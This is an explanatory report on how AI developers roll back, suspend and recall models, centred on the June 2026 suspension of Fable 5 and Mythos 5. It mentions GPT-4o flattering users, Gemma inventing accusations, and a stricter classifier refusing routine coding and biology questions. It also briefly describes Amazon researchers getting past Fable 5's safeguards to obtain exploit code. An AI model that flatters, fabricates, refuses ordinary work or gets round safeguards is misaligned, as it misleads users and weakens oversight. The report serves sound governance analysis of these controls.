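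Conversations are plain text that any version can read, so a restored model also reads whatever the faulty one wrote in them. The April update to GPT-4o had changed when the model saved memories about users, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not report removing the memories saved while the update was live.

A rollback may restore a version with the same fault. On the weekend of the GPT-4o complaints, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, according to Nolan, but the rollback undid only the latest one. If he meant the phrase literally, the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. Sycophancy was a known weakness of language models long before April 2025, and a Georgetown Law brief found that it remained one across the industry after the rollback. The brief cites Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who expected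 a full solution to require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced" behaviour, but neither of its two posts includes a measurement comparing that version with the one it replaced. Users could tell that the most extreme flattery had stopped, but they had no way to know how much of the milder kind had been there all along.

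## Switching a model off everywhere at once

Rollback works only if the operator has an earlier version that it can safely and lawfully serve. Otherwise, it must refuse every request for the model until someone solves the problem. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after launching them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, no government had previously caused the suspension of general access to an AI model.

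### How a suspension works

An operator begins a suspension by marking the model's name as unavailable. The control plane then returns an error for each request instead of passing it to a replica. On the night of 12 June, Anthropic's API began answering requests for Fable 5 with error 404, the standard web code for "not found", and a message recommending Opus 4.8.

Cloud companies retire old models in much the same way, but with more warning. In a typical example from Google Cloud's release notes, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), Google announced on 8 July that it would shut down xAI's Grok 4.1 models on 20 August, after which any request naming them would fail with error 400. Customers had six weeks to change their software.

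A model can have several names and addresses, and the operator has to block them all. For Fable 5, AWS gave Bedrock customers two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and its sample code used a different form of the model's name for each. If AWS had blocked only one endpoint, programs that used the other would have kept getting answers.

Each partner that runs its own control plane has to repeat the step. Anthropic can refuse requests on its own systems, but it has to ask Amazon to refuse them on Amazon's. Companies further down the chain lose the model once their supplier refuses it, even if they do nothing. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a mild case from 16 July, when trouble at an upstream provider caused errors for Copilot users who had chosen Fable 5. At the worst point 30.85% of requests failed, and service recovered only when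 the provider fixed the fault. A complete refusal upstream would have raised that figure to 100%. A reseller still has good reason to act, because users would otherwise keep choosing a model that returns only errors.

The apps then need another default model. An app can easily open new conversations with a different model, but a session already tied to the suspended one may be unable to continue. On 12 June, new sessions moved to another model, while existing ones ended with an error. Customers' own programs also received the error unless the customers had set up a substitute.

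Finally, the operator can unload the replicas, which means clearing the weights from the chips' memory.

### Refusing requests and unloading weights

The replicas of a suspended model remain ready to run until the operator unloads them, although no ordinary request can reach them. The operator can therefore resume service just by reversing a setting. However, the idle replicas occupy chips that other models could use to handle the work displaced by the suspension. The longer a suspension seems likely to last, the stronger the case for unloading.

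Unloading replicas also protects more than refusing requests. Refusal works only if every request passes through the name check, so an internal tool or a forgotten test address might still reach a loaded replica, whereas an unloaded replica cannot answer anyone. The stored weights file survives both steps, and someone with access to it and enough chips could start a new replica.

Refusing new requests before unloading the model lets replicas finish or cleanly abandon the answers they have begun. It also keeps the model from answering new requests if fleet software reloads it. This software commonly keeps a set number of replicas running and starts new ones when some disappear, so an operator who unloads the model without changing that setting could find it loaded again a few minutes later.

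Neither Anthropic nor its partners has disclosed whether they unloaded Fable 5 during the suspension. The speed of its return does not show whether they did, because operators had hours to reload the model after the order was lifted and before service resumed. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking the public name was probably not enough, and the company would have had to change permissions on internal systems too. Anthropic did not describe how it did this in its 12 June statement.

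### The order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. AWS and GitHub were opening access to Fable 5 gradually, so some of their customers may not have received it before the order came. Even so, Anthropic described Fable 5 on 12 June as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main partners. According to Anthropic's 30 June account, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with senior officials. The same reports mention fears about unauthorised Chinese access.

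At 5:21pm New York time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce that barred all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the national-security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company disputed that this justified a halt, but it complied.

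### Why a rule for some users became a halt for all

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic did so because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A control plane can identify which account sent a request, which API key the program used and roughly where the request came from, but none of these establishes a person's nationality. Blocking every request from outside the United States would have missed foreign nationals living in the country. Checking the account holder would not have worked for businesses either, because a company's account may serve thousands of employees, or customers whose names Anthropic never learns. Resellers add another company between Anthropic and the user.

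Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick but unreliable, and checking passports would have taken far longer than the order allowed. Even an accurate check would have let many foreign nationals through. If 100 million of them used the model, a check that wrongly admitted one in every thousand would admit 100,000. Each of those admissions could breach the order, while wrongly refusing an American would not, so a company in that position has a strong reason to refuse everyone.

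A short customer list did not solve the problem for Mythos 5. Anthropic had approved each organisation that used the model, so it already had something close to the list of trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed. It could not use that list because the order distinguished people by nationality, and the list did not record which employees were foreign nationals.

The order would have been easier to apply in part if it had named countries, accounts or organisations, or if it had given the company a few weeks to check its customers. The government took the first approach two weeks later, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

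### The evening of 12 June

Only one channel has a measured cut-off time. Some of the other evidence for when channels stopped comes from public notices. The table gives times in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York.

| Channel | Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the order arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anthropic receives the order | 12 June, 21:21 | 0 |
| Anthropic's status page | Notice that the company has suspended both models | 13 June, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min |
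| Claude website and Claude Code | Fable 5 still works for one user | 13 June, 01:01 | 3 h 40 min |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice that Anthropic has asked AWS to revoke access | 13 June, 01:26 | 4 h 5 min |
| Anthropic's API | Last successful answer to one account | 13 June, 01:58 | 4 h 37 min |
| Anthropic's API | First refusal to the same account | 13 June, 01:59 | 4 h 38 min |
| GitHub Copilot | Notice that GitHub has suspended the model | 12 June, no time given | Unknown |
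| Vercel's gateway | Notice that Vercel has suspended the model | No date or time given | Unknown |

Anthropic titled its status notice *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The monitoring services IsDown (2026) and Pulsetic (2026), which copy companies' status pages, both recorded it at 00:50 UTC. But Fable 5 was still answering some users. The developer Simon Willison noted at 01:01 that he could use it on the Claude website and in Claude Code.

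Willison (2026) then ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded, and the 37th failed at 01:59, which was 69 minutes after the status notice. His log is the best measurement of the halt. It shows that the API was still answering at least one customer 4 hours and 37 minutes after the order arrived. Other accounts may have kept access for longer, and the log doesn't show when the website or Claude Code stopped.

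It is also unclear how much of that time Anthropic spent on engineering. Someone had to read the letter, decide what it required, inform the partners and write a public statement before anyone changed the control plane. The company may also have had some warning. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If those requests came before the order, the company could have already prepared for a halt.

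#### The partners

AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". IsDown and Pingoru (2026), another monitoring service, both recorded the notice at 01:26 UTC, and Reuters reported it in a story dated 12 June. Anthropic had therefore contacted AWS at least half an hour before its own API refused Willison. It is unclear from the notice whether AWS had already cut off customers by then or was about to.

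The labels on these notices were misleading. Pingoru's copy lists the affected service as Bedrock in Northern Virginia, although the text covered every region. On 15 June AWS wrote that both models remained unavailable everywhere and, in the same update, that it was resolving the event. Pingoru's record marks the incident as resolved on 16 June, about two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

GitHub added its notice to the top of its launch announcement, with the date but no time. If GitHub used San Francisco time, it published the notice before 07:00 UTC on 13 June, less than ten hours after the order. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* has no date or time. Vercel wrote that it had suspended the model for all users and did not know "if or when" access would return. Because its gateway could reach Fable 5 through three suppliers, blocking the model's name at the gateway was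 safer than waiting for all three to refuse requests.

Google and Microsoft left much less of a record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on 9 June but have no entry for its suspension in the rest of the month. By August, Microsoft had not added a note about the suspension to its launch post. On 30 June, however, Anthropic listed AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as the services where it still had to re-enable access, so both companies had lost the model. The missing notice matters less for Foundry, where Anthropic's own machines most likely handled the requests and Anthropic could refuse them directly. The public record does not show which day the model stopped on Google Cloud.

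#### How far the halt reached

Together, the notices and Anthropic's list cover every sales route the company announced at launch, plus two resellers. This is strong evidence that a developer can get a model suspended across several companies' clouds. The notices are weaker evidence that every route closed on the same night, and they don't include the number of answers the model gave after the order. Anthropic and its partners would have those numbers in their logs, but have not published them.

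Stopping Mythos 5 mattered more than stopping Fable 5 because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but there is less public evidence that it stopped. Only approved customers could call it, and none of them published a test like Willison's, so outsiders have only Anthropic's and AWS's statements that it was switched off.

Some businesses also had to look for the model in products they had bought. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to check whether a vendor could still route requests to a suspended model. Its examples were sales platforms and coding tools used by international employees. The firm also recommended recording when access ended and which model replaced it. If many companies followed this advice, their combined records would give a better picture of the halt than the public notices do.

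### The return

The models came back in stages, starting with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved it for some American organisations. Bove counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had produced "significant progress".

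The order in which the two models returned makes sense given what the control plane can check, although it looks odd if one considers only how dangerous they are. Anthropic could reopen Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but it had no comparable list for Fable 5, which was open to anyone with a suitable account. Neither Anthropic nor Bove explains how the approved organisations were to treat their own foreign employees.

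The suspension applied to particular models, so other Claude models remained on sale throughout and Microsoft could still expand its Claude service. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude generally available on Foundry on 29 June, with the two newest models still missing.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post that Willison copied to his blog, Anthropic announced that it would "begin restoring access tomorrow". On 1 July it restored Fable 5 on its developer platform, the Claude website, Claude Code and its workplace product Claude Cowork. It promised to re-enable the model on the three partner clouds "as quickly as possible".

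The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod reports in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the model answered a test prompt at 06:50 UTC on 1 July. It was then 23:50 on 30 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so Bedrock may have resumed service before some of Anthropic's own products.

The return to Bedrock was incomplete, however. Classmethod tried three ways of reaching the model:

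- A request with the "us" prefix, which AWS can process in any of three American regions, succeeded.
- Requests with the "global" prefix failed. From Northern Virginia they produced an internal server error, and from Tokyo an error about data-retention settings.
- Requests to the bedrock-mantle endpoint returned error 404 in all five regions that Classmethod tried, with a message that the model "does not exist".

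AWS had used that last endpoint in its sample code on launch day. The catalogue also listed Fable 5 as active in Tokyo, where the test failed. Classmethod could not identify the causes, and a wrong setting in its own account may explain the Tokyo error. But the test shows that one cloud company can have a model on and off at the same time, depending on the address and the form of the name. A customer who tried only bedrock-mantle that morning would have reported that Fable 5 was still off while another AWS customer was using it. The same could happen during a halt.

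Both resellers announced the return on 1 July, Vercel in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) and GitHub in a post on X saying it had re-enabled the model in Copilot. A copy of GitHub's post on traeai (2026), a Chinese website, shows the time as 8:32pm without a time zone. That would be 12:32 UTC on 1 July if the time is China's, or 03:32 UTC on 2 July if it is California's. Because these times are 15 hours apart, we cannot tell from the post whether Copilot came back before or after the other channels.

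The dates for the remaining two clouds are less certain. When Claude Sonnet 5 launched on Google's platform on 30 June, Google Cloud told developers in a forum post that Fable 5 would "also be returning soon". Its release notes up to 15 August have no entry for the return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access "soon after" 1 July, but gives no exact dates.

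### The classifier that came with it

Anthropic suspended Fable 5, then brought it back with the same weights and a tighter filter. Zheng told Vercel's customers that it was the same model they had used between 9 and 12 June, with updated safety classifiers.

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as with Fable 5's other classifiers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

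The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to every way around the safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it. A small failure rate can also matter more than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a user who triggers the filter dozens of times is easier to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly to find such patterns. Still, the figure measures how often the filter stops a single attempt, not how often it stops a determined person.

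The stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only low-risk material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and said Amazon's technique fell within it. The new classifier blocks more of the requests in that margin, including some routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false alarms in coding and promised to reduce them, but did not publish their rate.

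## Copies of the weights held by cloud partners and customers

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on its own systems, but it had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. Whether a developer on its own can stop a model depends on who has three easily confused powers. A company possesses the weights if it has a copy it could load. It operates the model if it controls the machines and decides which replicas run. It is entitled to order a stop if a contract, a licence or a law gives it that right.

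The right to stop a copy of a model and the technical ability to do so often belong to different organisations. A developer may be entitled to stop a copy that it cannot access, while the data centre's owner could stop it in minutes but has no right to.

| Arrangement | Who possesses a copy | Who operates the model | What the developer's right to stop it rests on | Can the developer stop it alone? |
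|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fleet on rented chips | Developer, on someone else's machines | Developer | Its own control of the service | Yes |
| Service run by a cloud partner | Partner | Partner | Contract with the partner | No |
| Government or disconnected installation | Government, contractor or cloud provider | The same bodies | Contract, if it includes such a right | No |
| Customer's private deployment | Customer, perhaps in encrypted form | Customer, sometimes with the vendor's help | Contract or licence | Only if the design lets it withhold keys |
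| Published weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Anyone with suitable chips | Licence, if it includes such a right | No |

### Rented chips and partner-run services

A developer can operate a model on hardware it doesn't own, as Anthropic does with the version of Claude hosted on Azure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the company also sets the usage limits on that service and may send requests to its main cloud instead of AWS. In both cases, Anthropic can refuse requests and unload replicas without anyone else's permission.

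A cloud provider hosting a copy of the weights still has some power over it. The provider can cut off the machines, and on ordinary servers it may be able to take the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that weights normally sit unencrypted in a server's memory while the model runs. Anyone who controls the host's operating system or has physical access to the machine could read them.

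On Bedrock, by contrast, each AWS region where the service is available has one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer whose models Bedrock sells, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the accounts. To remove a model that runs in several regions, AWS itself would therefore have to delete it from the account in each region.

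AWS describes this separation to reassure customers that Anthropic and other developers cannot read their prompts. The separation also prevents a developer from unloading a replica or checking the logs to see whether the model is still serving requests.

OpenAI is in a similar position on Azure. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, where they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or its API. If OpenAI disabled a model on that API, the Azure copies would keep running until Microsoft acted. Microsoft also manages the machines and endpoints for the other developers' models it sells as a "serverless API". Foundry's catalogue therefore includes both models that only Microsoft can stop directly and Claude models that Anthropic can stop.

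Some customers prefer to have the cloud company operate the model. InfoQ (2026) quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer who expected Anthropic's role as operator to cause friction in German companies and found OpenAI's models on Azure "much easier to get approved". If a customer chooses a Microsoft-run model for this reason, the model's developer cannot withdraw it directly.

AWS complied with Anthropic's request in June, but the request stemmed from a government order, so AWS had good reason to cooperate. We can't infer from this case what a partner would do if a developer wanted to withdraw a profitable model for reasons the partner disputed.

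### Government and private installations

The best evidence about copies inside government systems comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on two military uses of Claude. A departmental memo warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

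The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that contradict the memo. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it. It also cannot replace the model with a safer one on its own, because the cloud providers and the department test every new version before approving it.

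Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a company official who wrote that any update would need the approval of both the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it had this control, but the denial is credible because the government had every reason to disprove it and offered no evidence against it. By August the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had a back door.

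Anthropic's agreement for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called this "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used the model. The military version includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

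The government, on the other hand, could stop using the model without Anthropic's help. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to cease all use of the company's technology. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks. Blocking access in this way leaves any copies where they are. For removing Anthropic's products from its own systems, the Department of War allowed 180 days. (The court later ruled the measures against Anthropic unlawful.)

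Private companies can also have a proprietary model on their own premises. NVIDIA announced in April 2026 that Google's Gemini models were available in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for customers' own sites. Google offers it both connected and "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. Google describes the product as fully managed, so the customer may house the machines while Google maintains the software. At an air-gapped site, however, Google cannot send a stop command over the network, so it depends on the customer to let someone in or carry out the instruction.

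### What a contract can require

When the developer cannot directly control a copy, it can at least have the holder agree to a suspension clause, which requires the holder to stop serving the model on notice. For emergencies, the clause should name who can give that notice and set a deadline in hours. It should also require the holder to stop first and dispute the reasons later, because an argument over whether the danger is real could otherwise delay the shutdown too long.

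Stopping the service doesn't delete the weights, so the contract also needs to require the holder to delete them. This requirement should cover stored weights, backups, and copies on test machines and in every region. The holder may then have to provide a certificate of deletion, which is a signed statement of what it erased and when. If the statement is false, the developer can use it as evidence in court. But the certificate's accuracy depends on the holder's records, which can miss copies because an employee can copy the weights without changing the original file.

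AWS and Microsoft wrote their data-protection pages for customers, and neither page sets out a duty to delete a developer's weights. Microsoft lets customers delete their fine-tuned models at any time, but this option doesn't cover the base model that OpenAI supplied.

O'Brien and colleagues warned developers in 2023 to be careful about partners who hold weights. Contracts partly restrain partners that want to keep their reputation and their access to future models. They are much less effective against a holder that has decided to break with the developer, or one whose government has told it not to comply.

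### Keys that the developer can withhold

A developer can keep control of a copy it hands over by encrypting the weights. The holder cannot read the file without the key, and the developer decides which machines may have the key.

The developer relies on confidential computing to decide whether to release a key. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's owner can run the program without reading or altering it. The hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. In a process called attestation, the developer remotely checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's and compares the measurement with the software it expected. Attestation can also serve as proof to outsiders.

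Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, built a prototype file format that shows how this works:

1. The developer encrypts each block of weights with its own random key, then encrypts all those keys with a master key.
2. It writes the conditions for using the model into the file and signs them, so that a later change would be noticeable.
3. A machine that wants to load the model sends these conditions, along with measurements of itself, to a key broker. This is a server that the developer or another trusted party runs.
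4. If the machine meets the conditions, the broker returns the master key.
5. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design in which the whole software package stays "inert" until it reaches hardware that has passed attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, lists protecting model weights as one of the two main reasons for adopting this approach.

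To withdraw the model, the developer sets the broker to refuse requests for the key. From then on, no machine can load the encrypted file, however many copies exist. But this doesn't stop replicas that are already running. In the design of Zhu and colleagues, the machine decrypts each block once and keeps the readable version in memory, so it doesn't need the key again. A replica could go on answering until somebody restarted it. The same gap appears in Microsoft's description of fine-tuned models, which says the company encrypts stored models "when not deployed for inferencing".

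Revocation also fails if the holder has kept the key. Software encryption alone cannot prevent this, because a person who controls an ordinary machine can copy the key or the decrypted weights from its memory. The developer therefore needs attestation, so that it can release the key only to hardware running software that the developer has inspected and that will not save the key or export the weights.

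NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that when a customer runs a proprietary model on its own machines, such a design should stop the machине's administrator from reading the weights or extracting the keys. It does not protect against physical attack, a flaw in the inference software, or a corrupt administrator of the key-release system, who could keep approving machines after the developer had revoked permission. The customer can still switch the machines off, which would disrupt a business that needs continuous service but would not hinder a developer that wants the model stopped.

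Customers can use keys against the cloud company in the same way. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that when a customer encrypts a customised Bedrock model with its own key, AWS needs a permission called a grant to use that key. If the customer withdraws the grant, AWS should no longer be able to decrypt the stored model, even though it has the file and runs the machines.

### Permissions that expire

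A developer can stop running replicas by giving each one permission to run for a limited time. The replica must renew this permission before it expires. If the broker denies the renewal, the attested software stops answering and erases the weights from memory.

Suppose each permission lasts L hours and a replica renews it when r hours remain. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the replicas have between r and L hours left at the moment the developer revokes permission. On average they have

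(L + r)/2.

A hypothetical partner runs 1,000 replicas, each with a four-hour permission that it renews when one hour remains. If the developer revokes permission at noon, every replica keeps running until at least 13:00, because even those about to renew have an hour left. About 333 stop in each of the next three hours, the last at 16:00. The average replica runs for (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 hours after the revocation, so the fleet does 2,500 replica-hours of unwanted work.

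The one-hour reserve keeps the service running if the broker fails. Without it, the average falls to two hours, but any interruption at the broker immediately starts shutting down healthy replicas. A developer that wants every replica to survive an outage of r hours must therefore let every replica run for at least r hours after a revocation.

A cooperative partner could refuse requests for the model much sooner than this, so expiry is most useful as a backstop. It stops the model even if the partner ignores the order, provided the hardware protection holds and the software has a clock the partner cannot turn back.

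Short-lived permissions are already common for customer access. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, customers can create temporary API keys that last at most 12 hours. These keys control who can send requests, but not whether a replica may keep the weights in memory.

#### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers propose building the expiry into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. When the chip has used up the licence, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another.

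*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a version that would be hard to remove. Thousands of small circuits, spread throughout the chip, would each control an essential function, such as addition or the movement of data. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts one for every operation. At zero, it blocks the function it controls. Because the circuit counts operations instead of hours, it doesn't need a trustworthy clock. To prevent the owner from reusing an old licence, the circuit generates a new random number that each licence has to match.

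Petrie estimates that each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 GPU. The estimate is calculated from a design rather than measured on a finished chip.

A chip licence is a crude way to withdraw one model. It stops everything that runs on the chip, including other companies' models, and it does nothing if the holder moves the weights to a chip without the circuits. Petrie's main concern is stolen and diverted chips, and a total stop makes more sense for those. A software permission tied to one set of weights is better suited to a model recall, though it is easier to attack.

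### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the performance loss from confidential computing vary widely. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection reduced the amount of text the models could process by about 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard software.

Much of the avoidable loss came from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each. In one synthetic test, each step of output required about 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the researchers bundled the commands, it took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also explain how to reproduce the large one. They didn't measure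 how long it takes to complete attestation or start a protected machine.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Mozilla researchers Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), reports a larger slowdown on an older chip. It tested two fairly small models on a single GPU in Google's cloud. Turning protection on reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the protected machine. A fleet running the first model would therefore lose 15.0% of its capacity and need 17.7% more machines to make up for it. The first word of an answer also took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive.

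The two studies used different chips, models and software, so the newer chip may explain only part of the difference. The low figure looks attainable for a large developer that can afford to tune its software. A customer that installs a standard package would probably get a result closer to Mozilla's, or worse.

Attestation seems to add little delay once the model is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a prototype that adds an attestation layer around a language model, and its tests found no slowdown in inference beyond that caused by the underlying confidential machine. Encrypted files take longer to load, however. In the tests of *CryptoTensors*, a model with 32 billion parameters took 95.0 seconds to load from an encrypted file and 41.4 seconds from an ordinary one. Most of the extra time seems to come from copying data, since decryption took only about 14% of the loading time for one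 large block. Better software could probably reduce the delay.

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one GPU. At that rate, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory takes less than 20 seconds. Even restarting each replica every few hours, so that it must request its key again, would use little machine time if the file were already nearby.

### The objection from disconnected sites

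If a copy's permission to run expires unless renewed, expiry can stop the copy even at a site that no message can reach. A disconnected customer may reject expiry for that reason. In its memo, the Department of War accused Anthropic of being able to disable a model during a military operation. Anthropic could show that it had no such power, but it would have had that power if the model had needed Anthropic to renew its permission every few hours.

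Longer permissions make the arrangement more acceptable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device for when the ordinary connection fails. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows licences on physical media and warns that users may try to forge them. But each extension delays the stop by the same amount. With a 30-day permission, a developer that revokes it one day after renewal has to wait another 29 days. If the site can continue indefinitely without renewal, the developer has lost control of the copy. Engineers can choose a duration between these extremes, but they can't guarantee both that a site can run independently and that the developer can stop it.

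The choice may be easier to accept if several independent parties must sign each renewal, as Petrie proposes. If three of five parties must approve, any three can stop the model by refusing, but the developer cannot stop it alone. A defence ministry might prefer that to relying on one company. It would probably prefer even more to issue the renewals itself, but then the developer would again have to ask the ministry to stop the model.

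### Published and stolen weights

All these technical methods require the developer to encrypt the weights before anyone else receives them, because the developer cannot add a key later to readable copies it has already published.

Google's Gemma models are an example. In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented news stories accusing her of misconduct. Google then removed the model from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reproduces Google's statement that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there and "never intended this". TechRadar dates the post 1 November and VentureBeat dates it 31 October, perhaps because of time zones. According to VentureBeat, Google said it was removing the model "to prevent confusion" and kept it available through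 the API.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but left it available through the API. Because Gemma is an open-weight model, people who had downloaded it could also keep running it on their own machines, with the same tendency to invent stories. Google said it wanted to keep the general public away from a developer tool, so the removal was not a failed recall. Even if Google had wanted every copy back, closing both AI Studio and the API would have stopped only the copies that Google ran.

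A full recall of published weights would require finding every holder, and no complete list exists because people can pass copies on. Each copy works without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it by refusing requests. The developer can take down its download page and ask other hosting sites and cloud companies to do the same. This makes the model harder to find and may persuade businesses to stop using it, but it doesn't affect copies people have already saved, which they can upload again under another name.

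A thief with readable weights can run them as freely as someone who downloaded published ones, but has no contract with the developer and good reason to hide. Protection therefore has to be in place before the theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends keeping weights encrypted even while the model runs, so that intruders who break into a server cannot read them. It acknowledges that this requires major changes to infrastructure and makes models harder to debug. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that hardware protection stops helping once the weights have left the protected machine. It proposes altering the model so that it performs little better than random guessing unless the user restores a secret set of weights. This protection fails if the thief also takes the secret set.

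## What keeps running after the switch: caches, sessions, queued jobs and derived models

When a developer starts refusing requests to a model, some work is still unfinished, even if the developer controls every copy. Replicas are partway through answers, jobs are waiting in queues, and programs that the model started earlier are running on other companies' machines. Residual service is the set of answers that a withdrawn model, or stored output from it, still supplies after the halt order.

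How urgently a leftover needs stopping depends on whether it can still produce new output from the withdrawn model or can only repeat old output. If a government halts a model because it helps attackers find software flaws, operators need to stop any running replica at once, because it can help find more flaws. They can take longer to search for saved answers, which can only repeat help the model has already given.

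### Half-finished answers and queued jobs

The control plane normally checks a model's name when a request arrives. A request that passed the check just before the halt keeps running on its replica until it finishes or someone aborts it. These requests produce little new output after the halt, because most answers take seconds and long ones take minutes. A customer can usually end an answer by closing the connection. The operator can end all of them by unloading the replicas, but users will then see incomplete answers.

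Batch jobs last longer. In a batch job, a customer submits a set of requests together and collects the results later, at a lower price. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, one batch can contain up to 100,000 requests. Most batches finish within an hour, and any still incomplete after 24 hours expire.

How much of a queued batch still runs after a halt depends on when the software checks the model's name. If it checks each request just before a replica starts on it, the remaining requests fail once the operator blocks the name. If it checks only once, early on, a batch submitted a minute before the halt could keep producing new answers for most of a day. Anthropic validates the requests after accepting the batch and reports errors only when the batch has ended, so a customer could submit a batch for a withdrawn model and learn of the refusal much later.

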